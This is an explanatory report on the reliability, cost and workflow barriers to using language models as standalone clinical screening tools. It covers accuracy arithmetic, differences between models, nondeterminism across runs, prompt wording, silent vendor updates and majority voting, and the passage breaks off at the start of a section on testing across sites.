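# Reliability, cost and workflow integration as barriers to standalone language-model screening in clinics

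## What a screening tool does and how its accuracy is measured

Large language models are computer programs that learn to read and write ordinary language by training on very large amounts of text. Hospitals and researchers have begun to use them for medical screening, which means testing many people, most of whom do not have the condition, to find those who need a closer look. Many of these tools score well in studies, but whether one can run in a clinic without a clinician checking its output depends partly on factors that a study's main score leaves out, such as how consistent the answers are and who acts on them.

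Diagnosis usually starts with a patient who has a complaint and ends with a judgement about what is wrong. Screening starts with people who have not complained. *NHS screening explained*, the British government's guide, compares screening to a sieve that most people pass through. Those who remain in it have a higher chance of the condition and go on to further investigation, which may include confirmatory tests. Those who pass through have a low chance of the condition, but they are not guaranteed to be free of it. According to the World Health Organization's guide *Screening programmes* (2020), the aim is early treatment that makes the condition rarer or less deadly, so a screening result has little value unless it leads to something useful.

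Screening with language-model tools works the same way, although many of the people screened are already patients, and the "condition" may be a need for a service, such as an operation or a specialist's visit.

### Reading the chart or questioning the patient

One type of screening tool reads existing clinic notes or the messages that patients send through a clinic's website. It usually draws this text from the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' charts and in which clinicians do most of their computer work. *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool to Triage* (Wang, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Stanford's hospital runs to find surgical patients who should also see a hospital physician. In *Screening Routine Clinical Notes for Epilepsy Surgery Candidates Using Large Language Models*, the same approach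 found 13 suitable patients whom nobody had previously considered for surgery. Nobody has to ask the patient anything, but the tool can find only what somebody wrote down. Mass General Brigham's *Autonomous AI Agents Developed to Detect Early Signs of Cognitive Decline* reports that the Boston hospital group's note-reading screen performed poorly on patients whose problem appeared only as an entry in a list, with no accompanying narrative.

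The other form questions the patient directly. HopeBot is a chatbot that works through the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question depression questionnaire. Guo, Lai and colleagues tested it on 132 adults in Britain and China (*Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot*, 2026). Patients type or speak their answers in their own words. The model asks again if an answer is ambiguous, then sorts it into one of the questionnaire's four answer categories. Ordinary code, separate from the model, gives each category its 0 to 3 points and adds them up, so the model cannot make arithmetic errors. No human takes part in the scoring or the feedback to the patient.

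Research so far has relied heavily on stored data. *Application of large language models in early screening of Alzheimer’s disease* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 studies. Of these, 17 used public datasets, many of them transcripts of recorded speech, and seven used real clinical data. One study built an automated interview.

### One patient, from chart to action

A clinic might use a note-reading tool to check a 74-year-old woman for memory problems. Software first gathers her notes from the past year. If her daughter called the clinic about unpaid bills and nobody recorded the call, the tool cannot take it into account. The software then assembles a prompt containing instructions for the model, the criteria for a memory concern, the format for the answer, and her notes. The model returns a few lines of text, perhaps a score and a reason, which ordinary code converts into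 either a flag (a positive result) or no flag. A flag goes to a list, an inbox or her chart, where a nurse or doctor reads it and books a memory test. If there is no flag, usually nothing happens. A questioning tool uses a conversation instead of notes, but the other steps are much the same.

Several factors affect this chain. The site matters from the start, because clinics differ in their patients and in how their staff write notes. Two models can also give different answers to the same prompt. When code converts the answer, the result depends on the threshold, the score at or above which the tool raises a flag. Costs build up throughout, from the fee for running the model to the staff time spent on each flag. Workflow matters at the end, because a flag helps the woman only if it reaches someone with the time and authority to book the test.

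### Four counts and five rates

To score a tool, researchers compare its output with a reference standard, the judgement or test that counts as the right answer. Every patient then falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) have the condition and get a flag, and false negatives (FN) have it and get none. False positives (FP) get a flag without having the condition, and true negatives (TN) have neither. The usual rates are fractions of these counts, and StatPearls' *Diagnostic Testing Accuracy*, an online medical reference, gives the standard formulas for all but prevalence:

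- Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the tool flags: TP / (TP + FN)
- Specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it leaves unflagged: TN / (TN + FP)
- Prevalence, the share of the screened group that has the condition: (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN)
- Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the condition: TP / (TP + FP)
- Negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged people who do not have it: TN / (TN + FN)

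Sensitivity and specificity have to be read together, because a tool that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100%. Some real tools have come close to flagging everybody. Bard, an early Google chatbot, identified 89% of the people with Alzheimer's disease from transcripts of 71 recordings in which people described a picture. But it correctly cleared only 28% of the healthy speakers with one prompt and 11% with another, according to the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*.

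When a screening tool flags a patient, the clinician needs to know the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the proportion of flagged patients who are ill. This can differ greatly from sensitivity, the proportion of ill patients whom the tool flags.

### Ten thousand patients

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 patients, 2% of whom have the condition, with a tool whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Those accuracy figures are realistic for language-model chatbots that screen for depression and anxiety. The review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* gives them sensitivities of 84% to 93% and specificities of 80% to 96%.

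Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 patients, 200 of whom have the condition. The tool finds 180 of them and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 980 of the 9,800 patients without the condition. Only 180 of its 1,160 flags are therefore correct, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 15.5%, even though the tool is 90% accurate. If the same tool were used where 20% of patients have the condition, most of its flags would be correct.

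| Of 10,000 patients | 2% prevalence | 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 2,000 |
| Cases found | 180 | 1,800 |
| Cases missed | 20 | 200 |
| False alarms | 980 | 800 |
| Correctly left unflagged | 8,820 | 7,200 |
| All flags | 1,160 | 2,600 |
| PPV | 15.5% | 69.2% |
| NPV | 99.8% | 97.3% |

The positive likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by one minus specificity, here 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of having the condition by nine, whatever the prevalence. At 2% prevalence, a flag raises the odds from 1:49 to 9:49, a probability of 15.5%. At 20%, it raises them from 1:4 to 9:4, or 69.2%. The probability after a flag is much lower in the first clinic because the odds before the test were much lower.

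The NPV of 99.8% at 2% prevalence is high largely because the condition is rare. Even a tool that never flagged anyone would have an NPV of 98%. A patient this tool does not flag has about a 1 in 440 chance of having the condition, compared with 1 in 50 before screening.

In *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record*, Miranti, Keyes and colleagues tested a model that reads notes after surgery for signs of wound infection. It caught every infection and had a specificity of 69.4%. They audited 5,299 operations, of which 146 had led to an infection, a prevalence just under 3%. If the specificity holds across all of them, the model raised about 1,580 false alarms, and its PPV was between 8% and 9%. The British government's *The pros and cons of screening* notes that wrong results add up when a programme screens large numbers of people, and that the follow-up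 can strain diagnostic services.

A PPV from one study is therefore a poor guide to the PPV in a clinic with a different prevalence. The best results in the epilepsy study were a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 96% and a PPV of 88%. If all three came from the same model, about a quarter of the patients must have been candidates. If only 2% had been candidates, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a PPV of about 33%.

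This arithmetic assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes, but they may not. Mass General Brigham's cognitive screen had a sensitivity of 91% when half of the test patients were cases. In a more realistic group, where a third were cases, its sensitivity fell to 62%, with a specificity of 98%. Lower prevalence alone cannot explain the drop, because sensitivity is calculated only from true cases. Either the cases in the second group were harder for the tool to detect, or there were too few of them for a reliable estimate. The whole study covered 200 patients.

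### Scores, thresholds and the AUC

Some tools return a yes or no, while others return a score or a stated risk, and someone has to choose the threshold for a positive result. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. If the clinic in the example lowers its threshold until sensitivity reaches 95% and specificity drops to 80%, the tool finds 190 cases instead of 180, and false alarms double from 980 to 1,960. That is 98 more false alarms for each extra case found. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the consequences of missed cases and false alarms, which accuracy statistics don't measure.

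Because sensitivity and specificity move with the threshold, researchers often report a measure that does not depend on it, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pick one true case and one non-case at random; the AUC is the chance that the tool gives the true case the higher score:

AUC = P(score of a random true case > score of a random non-case), with ties counting as half

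An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The example has 200 × 9,800 = 1,960,000 pairs of one patient with the condition and one without, and a tool with an AUC of 0.95 would rank 95% of them correctly.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this limitation with a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all the model's risks by 100 leaves its AUC at 0.91, but using the model would then mean advising against advanced surgery even for a woman at extremely high risk. The division ruins the model's calibration, which is the agreement between the risks a tool gives and the rates at which the condition occurs. If a tool is well calibrated, about ten of every 100 patients given a risk of 10% have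 the condition. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no AUC is high enough to label a model useful.

### What counts as the right answer

Errors in the reference standard carry over into all of these figures. HopeBot's scores agreed closely with those from the same questionnaire when participants filled it in themselves, with a median difference of one point. This shows that the chatbot reproduces the questionnaire, but Guo and colleagues are clear that showing it detects depression would take a comparison with a clinician's assessment. The questionnaire is itself imperfect, with a sensitivity of 77% to 88% and a specificity of 85% to 94% at the usual cut-off of 10 points. The World Health Organization puts depression at about 3.8% of the world's population. At that prevalence, a chatbot that reproduced the questionnaire's results exactly would have a PPV of about 37% at the best end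 of both ranges and 17% at the worst.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. In the cognitive study, an independent expert re-examined the cases where the tool and the reviewers disagreed and sided with the tool in 58% of them, so some of the tool's apparent errors were the reviewers' mistakes. But the expert looked only at disagreements, and so would not have caught a case that both the tool and the reviewers missed.

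### Degrees of standalone use

A standalone tool's output determines what happens next without a clinician checking it first. Tools vary in how independently they operate. The least independent only advise a clinician, who still reviews every patient. Others clear negative results automatically, and staff review only the flagged patients. The most independent also act on the flags, by sending a letter or booking a referral.

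In the 10,000-patient example, if the tool clears patients automatically, nobody looks at 8,840 people, 20 of whom have the condition. If it also acts on its flags automatically, 980 people get a letter or a referral they did not need. Most of the reduction in staff work comes from automatic clearing. The infection model cut manual screening by 66%, but a hospital gets that reduction only if its staff stop reading the charts the model has cleared.

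The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, which guides the wording of American billing codes for medical software, classifies software somewhat differently. In its 2026 revision, assistive software only points to relevant data, augmentative software produces a score or category for a clinician to use, and autonomous software reaches its own conclusions. Autonomous software has three levels. At the first, a clinician must accept or reject each recommendation. At the second, the clinician can stop an action before it happens. At the third, the software acts and continues unless a clinician steps in.

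Under this scheme, a tool can be autonomous while a doctor still makes every decision, so readers can't tell from the word alone who checks the output. Mass General Brigham calls its cognitive screen "fully autonomous" because it needs no human intervention or prompting once it is in place. That describes how the tool gets from notes to a flag. A hospital could still have a neurologist read every chart afterwards, or have no one check the results.

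## Different answers from different models and from repeated runs

A clinic that stops checking a model's output relies on that particular model to be right and to give the same answer if asked twice. A good score in a study does not guarantee either. When researchers run several models on the same patients, the models often disagree about who needs attention, and a single model sometimes gives a different answer when run again on the same patient.

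### Six models and one clinic's messages

Patients of Mass General Brigham's epilepsy clinic can message it through a web portal. Most messages are routine, but a few describe something dangerous, such as a new seizure despite treatment or a bad reaction to a drug. In *Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening*, Moura Junior, Gallani and colleagues tested whether six models could pick out the urgent ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini ran on Microsoft's cloud service. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, Google's Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B ran on the hospital's own systems, which was possible because they are open-weight models that anyone can download.

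The study now covers 1,303 messages, 134 of them urgent, according to *Hospital-run AI rivals cloud models in flagging urgent portal messages* (Bruce, 2026). GPT-5 missed none of the urgent messages, which is a strong result, although a true miss rate of up to about 2.7% could still produce it by luck. One locally run model matched the cloud models. The first version of the study, a preprint on 503 messages, shows how many false alarms each model raised at its level of sensitivity.

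Those 503 messages were a random sample of the ones patients had sent to the epilepsy service between 2016 and early 2020. Every model received the same prompt and only the text of the message, with no chart, earlier correspondence or worked examples, and had to return an urgency label and a message type. For the reference standard, five neurologists with epilepsy training labelled each message independently after practising on 50 others until they agreed well.

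The five neurologists still disagreed about the urgency of 119 messages, so the models were scored against two standards. The unanimous standard covers only the 384 messages that all five labeled the same way. The majority standard covers all 503 and uses the label that at least three of them chose. The table's counts of missed messages and false alarms are calculated from the majority rates, which imply 60 urgent messages and 443 non-urgent ones.

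| Model | Runs on | Sensitivity / specificity, unanimous | Sensitivity / specificity, majority | Urgent messages missed (of 60) | False alarms (of 443) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Cloud | 100% / 87% | 98% / 79% | 1 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | Cloud | 100% / 92% | 88% / 87% | 7 | 59 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Hospital | 100% / 94% | 82% / 88% | 11 | 53 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Cloud | 100% / 94% | 78% / 89% | 13 | 50 |
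| Gemma 3 27B | Hospital | 100% / 85% | 75% / 81% | 15 | 82 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Hospital | 69% / 98% | 57% / 95% | 26 | 23 |

On the unanimous standard, five of the six models caught every urgent message, and the authors conclude that such systems can rule out urgent messages "without missing a single true urgent case". But that standard contains only 13 urgent messages, and catching all 13 is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 75%. The standard also excludes 47 of the 60 messages that a majority of the neurologists called urgent, presumably the harder ones. A tool used in a clinic has to handle those too, so the majority columns are the better guide.

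Based on those columns, a clinic would have to choose between one missed message with 95 false alarms (GPT-5) and 26 missed messages with 23 false alarms (GPT-OSS 20B). Choosing by overall accuracy would favor the wrong model, GPT-OSS 20B, which scores highest at 90.3% because most messages are not urgent and it rarely flags anything. A tool that never flagged a message would be 88.1% accurate, higher than the other five models.

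Models run inside the hospital varied in accuracy. Llama 4 Scout performed similarly to GPT-4o, missing four more urgent messages but raising six fewer false alarms, while GPT-OSS 20B missed more than 40% of urgent messages.

### Psychiatric interviews and brain-bleed reports

The spread also appears outside portal messages; Stanford's team found one across the five models it compared for its surgical tool. In psychiatry, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026), in *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, gave five models the transcripts of 555 interviews about stressful experiences, in which the interviewers did not ask directly about symptoms. The models had to judge whether each participant had an anxiety disorder, depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), or any current mental disorder. The reference standard was a separate structured diagnostic interview with each participant.

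Accuracy ranged from 49%, for GPT-4o Mini on anxiety, to 86%, for GPT-4.1 Mini on depression. Only 14.6% of the participants had depression, so a tool that never flagged anyone would be 85.4% accurate. GPT-4.1 Mini was also the most accurate model on anxiety, at 72%, but never flagging anyone would give 73%. The study therefore also reports the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the yes-or-no answers match the reference standard. A coefficient of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect agreement. The models' coefficients were weak, ranging from 0.16 to 0.38.

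No model was best at everything. GPT-4.1 Mini did best on all three specific disorders, but LLaMA 3 and GPT-5 Mini did best at judging whether someone had any current disorder, with 65% accuracy. On that question, GPT-4.1 Mini was right for only 56% of white participants and 52% of the others. The models also differed in how much their accuracy varied by sex. On depression, LLaMA 3 was right for 89% of men and 72% of women, a gap of 17 points, compared with 5 points for GPT-5 Mini.

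Zhu and colleagues then examined the reasons that GPT-4.1 Mini wrote before each answer. When it missed anxiety or PTSD, it had often listed the symptoms and then mentioned that the person was coping, still working or had support from friends. Zhu and colleagues warn that a model's written reasons are not a reliable record of how it reached its answer. But if a model tends to discount symptoms in people who cope well, running it a second time will probably not help those people.

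In the third comparison, language models check other software. Fourteen hospitals used a commercial tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. Testing how well it worked required knowing which scans showed a bleed, but reading thousands of reports by hand takes too long. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, instead had nine models read the radiologists' conclusions. Two radiologists reviewed 1,726 of these conclusions by hand and excluded 236 as too vague to classify, leaving 1,490 for scoring the models.

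The question was about as simple as a medical question gets: does this paragraph report a fresh bleed? The answers still varied widely. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, did no better than guessing. Llama 3.1 8B caught 95% of the bleeds but correctly cleared only 38% of the reports without one. Llama 3.3 70B managed 85% and 72%, and GPT-4o 75% and 81%. (The numbers in the Llama names give the size in billions of weights.)

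The two largest models had the highest AUC, 0.78, but the authors note that larger models did not consistently beat medium-sized ones. Granite 3 8B came third with 0.72, ahead of Llama 3.1 8B at 0.67. These figures probably underestimate performance in everyday use, because the radiologists mainly reviewed reports on which the models and the scan-reading tool had disagreed.

### Why a medical benchmark does not settle the choice

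The model that leads on a general test of medical knowledge may not be the best at screening, so these tests can't replace such comparisons. They mostly consist of exam-style questions with one correct option, and the score is the share the model gets right. In screening, positives are rare, so a model can be right about most patients and still miss many of the positives, as GPT-OSS 20B did with 26 of the 60 urgent messages. A screening model also needs a threshold for which patients are worrying enough to flag, and an exam score doesn't measure where that threshold is.

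In the portal-message study, skill at one task did not carry over to another, even though the same prompt asked for both about the same message. GPT-OSS 20B was the most accurate at judging urgency (90.3%) and Gemma 3 27B the least (80.7%). At identifying the message type, such as a prescription question or a referral request, Gemma 3 27B was the most accurate (86.2%), while GPT-OSS 20B scored 72.8%. If a model's rank changes between two questions about one short message, its rank on a licensing exam is weak evidence of how well it will answer either.

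*Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) introduces a benchmark for patient portal messages that tests whether a model can sort a clinician's inbox by urgency. This is much closer to what a clinic needs, but a ranking does not show which messages can safely wait. Models with similar AUCs can also flag different patients.

### How one model gives two answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. For each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

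P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose that for a borderline message "Urgent" scores 2.0, "Non-urgent" scores 1.8, and all other tokens score far lower. The tool answers "Urgent" 55% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 73% of the time at 0.2. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring token approaches 100%, and at a setting of 0 the software simply takes the top token.

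Random variation has more opportunities to change the verdict when the model writes a reason first, as in the psychiatric study, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. If one run begins with the patient's poor sleep and another with her supportive family, the two runs may reach different verdicts.

Setting the temperature to 0 often doesn't make repeated runs give the same answer, though many studies assume that it does. The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A language model performs enormous numbers of such additions for every token.

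The order changes because servers save time by processing requests from many users together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the chip splits up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch, which slightly changes the totals, and that these differences build up through the model's layers until they sometimes change a token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports an argument from the company Thinking Machines Lab that this is the main cause. The chip's individual routines can give the same result every time for inputs of the same shape, but the user can't control what else is in the batch. The answer about a patient can therefore depend on how busy the server was when her notes arrived.

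These differences are tiny, and they flip an answer only when two tokens have nearly equal scores, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. Clear-cut cases will get the same answer each time, so the patients at risk are the borderline ones. Engineers can remove the effect with special routines that give identical output regardless of the batch, although *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that this has a downside.

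Users cannot always choose the settings, either. Moura Junior and colleagues fixed the temperature at 0 and the random seed (the starting point for the random draws) wherever they could, and saw no material change between runs. Microsoft's cloud service did not let them do this for GPT-5 Mini, which ran at a temperature of 1 and varied slightly. Zhu and colleagues used the providers' default settings. *Screening Routine Clinical Notes for Epilepsy Surgery Candidates Using Large Language Models* also used the defaults, explaining that they balance helpfulness, safety and creativity, although screening does not usually call for creativity.

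### How often the answer changes

The simplest measure of repeatability is the share of patients who get the same answer in every run. For rare conditions that share can be misleadingly high, because two runs that flag almost nobody will agree almost always. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

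A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two runs over 10,000 patients each flag 500 people and agree on 97% of all patients, kappa is about 0.68, because chance would produce 90.5% agreement. The runs disagree on 300 people, half flagged only in the first run and half only in the second, so 30% of the flags from either run are missing from the other.

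*AI in Hand and Wrist Radiography* tested five newer models, running each five times on X-rays of broken wrists. Kappa for agreement between runs on detecting the fracture varied widely, at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.46 for ChatGPT 5.3, 0.13 for Grok 4.1 and 0.12 for ERNIE 5.0. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a kappa close to 0 even though its answer changed for only one image in one of the five runs. Kappa was misleading here because every image showed a fracture, which made the agreement expected by chance almost total, so it should be reported with the raw agreement.

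That study also found that Claude Opus 4.6 was very consistent when asked repeatedly whether the fracture ran into the joint (kappa of 0.78), but it was correct only 52.4% of the time.

Doctors also disagree with one another when reading the same heart tracings. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* tested how well doctors and models could detect a heart attack caused by a blocked artery. Five runs of ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.49, and five runs of Gemini 3 Pro at 0.24. Five emergency specialists agreed with one another at 0.40, and five trainees at 0.09. The comparison slightly favors the models, because it sets one model's agreement with itself against the agreement between different people. A purpose-built neural network in the same study always gives the same output for a given tracing.

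Answers tend to be more consistent on text tasks, though not perfectly so. *Digital Registrar*, a system that extracts data from cancer pathology reports, ran GPT-OSS 20B on the same reports 30 times. The flip rate per case was 3.6% for whether a report was eligible for processing and 1.8% for which organ the cancer was in.

A stable average score can hide changes in individual answers. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol five times on questions about hospital patients, such as whether someone in intensive care would die within 24 hours. The overall score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, had a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points across the runs. But on one of the two question sets, the model gave the same final answer in all five runs for only 71% of the questions when it looked up the evidence itself, and for 75% when the researchers supplied it. The score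 stayed stable because answers that improved between runs offset those that got worse.

Differences between runs matter most when a tool acts on its own output. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, tested two small open-weight models in a simulated hospital record system, where a model can look up results and place orders. They ran 50 tasks five times each with identical inputs. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama 3.1 8B placed an order at least once in 43 tasks, and the orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 it ordered something in some runs and nothing in others. In 28 it recorded a different code, value or dose. The test's pass-or-fail grade did not reveal these differences in 22 of the 43 tasks, because every run failed.

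These were weak models run at a high temperature, and Llama passed 18% of its runs. The authors say their rates do not generalise. At a temperature of 0.05, Llama's orders still differed in 11 of 21 tasks, and those of the other model, Qwen3-4B, differed in 3 of 20. At a temperature of 0 on the authors' own server, the output was exactly reproducible.

### Small changes to the prompt

When a tool answers yes or no, the wording of its prompt acts as a threshold. A prompt to flag any possible case will produce more flags than a prompt to flag only definite ones, even if no numerical setting changes. In an early example, Bard gave very different results with two prompts.

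*Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* measured the effect of prompt wording on a related task, choosing research papers for a review. With short prompts that left out the selection criteria, models kept 98% to 99% of the relevant papers but rejected only 5% to 9% of the irrelevant ones. With detailed prompts that included the criteria, they kept 72% to 79% of the relevant papers and rejected 60% to 66% of the irrelevant ones. One of the detailed prompts instructed the model to include papers "only if they definitively match the inclusion criteria". These figures are averages over several models, and the effect of a prompt differed from model to model.

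In the clinic of 10,000 patients with 200 cases, a tool that performed as the short prompts did would find about 197 cases and raise about 9,100 false alarms. One that performed as the detailed prompts did would find 150 cases and raise about 3,600 false alarms. Neither would be much use, and the only difference between them would be a few sentences in the prompt.

Better prompt wording can improve both sensitivity and specificity. *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms* compared two prompts on 236 Dutch emergency reports. A minimal prompt had a sensitivity of 81.0% and a specificity of 92.9%. Adding context, explanations of terms and instructions about negated symptoms raised these to 85.9% and 94.3%. The gain in sensitivity is smaller than the margin of error on either figure, so part of it may be due to chance, and for some symptoms none of the additions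 helped.

Answers also depend on what the prompt leaves out. In the brain-bleed study, the prompt asked about "intracranial" bleeding without saying that the scalp lies outside the skull, and the models often counted scalp swelling as a bleed. *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* found an effect on repeatability as well. Models graded written summaries of fictitious patients five times, and kappa for Mistral Large rose from 0.66 to 0.80 when the prompt included a few graded examples.

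The number of cases in one prompt can also change a model's answers. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, had models sort 1,131 research abstracts. A model kept fewer of the relevant abstracts when it received all of them at once than when they were split across several files. A clinic that puts a day's patients into one request to save money may therefore not be using the model the way it was tested.

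### New versions and retired ones

A vendor can change the model behind a working tool by retiring the version a clinic tested, moving a general name such as "GPT-5" to a newer version, or altering the servers behind an unchanged name. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that a medical product's behaviour can then shift even if nobody has edited its code. A large enough shift may require reassessing the product or notifying the regulator.

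Published evidence also lags behind model releases. GPT-5 was more than a year old when Bruce reported in December 2026 that it had made no errors on 134 urgent messages. A clinic that starts now with a newer model cannot rely on that result.

A newer version of a model can introduce new errors as well as fix old ones. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual check of several Claude versions on programming tasks. Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in an extra layer of data, Sonnet 4 wrote in the wrong programming language, and Haiku 3.5 added explanations to output that was supposed to contain only code. Such lapses matter in screening because ordinary code reads the model's answer and turns it into a flag. If that code looks for the word "Urgent" in a fixed place and the new version puts it somewhere else, the tool may stop flagging people altogether, and clinic staff could mistake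 the lack of flags for a quiet day.

The obvious defence is pinning, which means calling a dated version of a model by its full name so that the vendor's newer releases do not replace it. This deals with planned upgrades but may not prevent every change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes a non-medical experiment that used the pinned version gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as an automated judge. In May 2026 the judge's preferences strongly influenced another AI system in eight repeats, with an average effect of 1.18. In June the same experiment gave exactly 0 in all eight. The paper confirms that the protocol and version name were the same and attributes the change to a silent update. This is one case, and an effect of exactly 0 every time could also come from a fault elsewhere in the experiment's software. Either way, a clinic's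 tool that worked in May could have stopped working in June under the same version name.

Pinning also ends when the vendor retires the version. *Silent Updates* (2026) lists questions for checking how openly providers handle such changes, and several would suit a hospital's contract talks. These include how many days' notice the provider gives before retiring a model, whether the old and new versions run side by side for a time, and whether the provider repeats its safety tests after an update and publishes the results. The overlap is especially useful because a clinic can run the same patients through both versions and review every patient for whom the model's answer changes.

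### Majority votes

A popular remedy for unstable answers is to run the model three times and take the majority. If a tool has a sensitivity of 90% and each run errs independently, the chance that at least two of the three runs catch a true case is

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

or 97.2%. Specificity would rise from 90% to 97.2% in the same way. In the clinic of 10,000 patients, the tool would find 194 cases instead of 180, and false alarms would fall from 980 to 274. The PPV would go from 15.5% to 41%. For three times the inference cost, this looks like a bargain.

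The calculation fails because the errors are not independent. Suppose half of the misses recur on every run, perhaps because the note describes the problem in an unusual way, and the other half happen by chance. Voting then raises sensitivity from 90% to only 94.2%. If all the misses recur on every run, sensitivity stays at 90% however many times the model runs.

In the abstract-sorting study, Figalová and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice under the same conditions, which gives a rough idea of how many errors repeat. The runs agreed on 91.7% of the abstracts, and each kept a little under 83% of the 316 relevant ones, missing about 55. Only 29 relevant abstracts were kept by one run but not the other, so both runs must have missed about 40 of the same ones. If the errors were independent, both would have missed only nine or ten of the same ones. If GPT-5.4 always misses some abstracts and misses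 the others by chance, a majority vote of three runs would raise sensitivity to about 87%, compared with 92% if the errors were independent. This estimate is based on only two runs, and on abstracts rather than patients. But the misses that Zhu and colleagues found in people who cope well look like the same kind of error.

Voting also doesn't help a tool that already runs at a temperature of 0 on a stable server, since all three answers will be identical. When answers do vary, voting makes them more consistent but not necessarily more correct. In the pathology system, the combined result of 30 runs was almost perfectly repeatable, but a model that was wrong about the same reports every time would be just as repeatable.

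In the brain-bleed study, a vote among the eight open-weight models did worse than Llama 3.3 70B alone, with an AUC of 0.62 against 0.78, even though a vote might be expected to help if models make different mistakes. Flanders and colleagues counted a report as positive when at least four models flagged it, so a tie counted as a bleed. The vote caught 88% of the bleeds but cleared only 37% of the reports without one. Several of the models produced many false positives, so the weaker models could outvote Llama.

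The authors nonetheless conclude that a group of models is more reliable than a single one. Their evidence is that the commercial scan-reading tool agreed better with labels from groups of models (Matthews coefficient 0.56 to 0.57) than with GPT-4o's labels (0.52). Agreement between two pieces of software doesn't show that the labels were right. Depending on which labels were used, the commercial tool's measured sensitivity ranged from 46% to 53% and its PPV from 59% to 74% on the same 29,766 scans.

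A clinic that is mainly concerned about missing cases can flag a patient if any of the three runs does. If the runs' errors are independent, this would raise sensitivity to 99.9% but lower specificity to 72.9%, producing about 2,660 false alarms among the 10,000 patients. If the errors repeat across runs, sensitivity rises less, and the staff who follow up the flags do the extra work.

Clinics can also use repeated runs to send a patient to a clinician whenever the runs disagree. This seems more promising than voting, because disagreement identifies the borderline cases, but it cannot catch an error that the model makes every time. On the evidence so far, asking the model how sure it is does not solve this problem. *Modern generative large language models in epilepsy care* describes a comparison in which the model gave different predictions for the same patient's case on different days, and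 its own rating of its certainty only partly tracked the changes.

### Keeping the model in the hospital

Holding the weights locally is the strongest protection against a vendor's changes, because nobody outside the hospital can update or retire the model. The hospital also controls the batches, the temperature and the surrounding software, and has to freeze all of these together. Moura Junior and colleagues mention that changing the hardware or the program that splits text into tokens can also alter the output slightly. Hospitals often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer digits so that it fits on cheaper machines, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did, and they then need to test the compressed copy.

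Local models can be good enough for some screening work. *Locally deployed large language model for real‐world lecanemab eligibility pre‐screening* used GPT-OSS 120B on reports from a German memory clinic to find patients who might qualify for lecanemab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease. On 99 held-out reports, the model was 94% accurate, compared with 80% for a set of hand-written rules. Its kappa of 0.90 measures agreement with the experts' judgement, not consistency across repeated runs. The hospital has to buy and maintain the machines, and the right model still depends on the task. The smaller GPT-OSS 20B missed 26 of the 60 urgent epilepsy messages at a temperature of 0 and with a fixed seed, and it would very probably miss the same ones again.

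## Testing a tool outside the place where it was built

A hospital that freezes its model and prompt can get the same answer about a patient every time, but the tool may still do worse at a hospital across town, where the patients and their charts are different. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) argue in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* that developers should expect this. They describe a pattern in which a model works well where it was trained and less well at a new hospital. It recovers once developers add the new hospital's data to the training, but at a third hospital it can be close to guessing again. They also count the same hospital at a later date as a new site.

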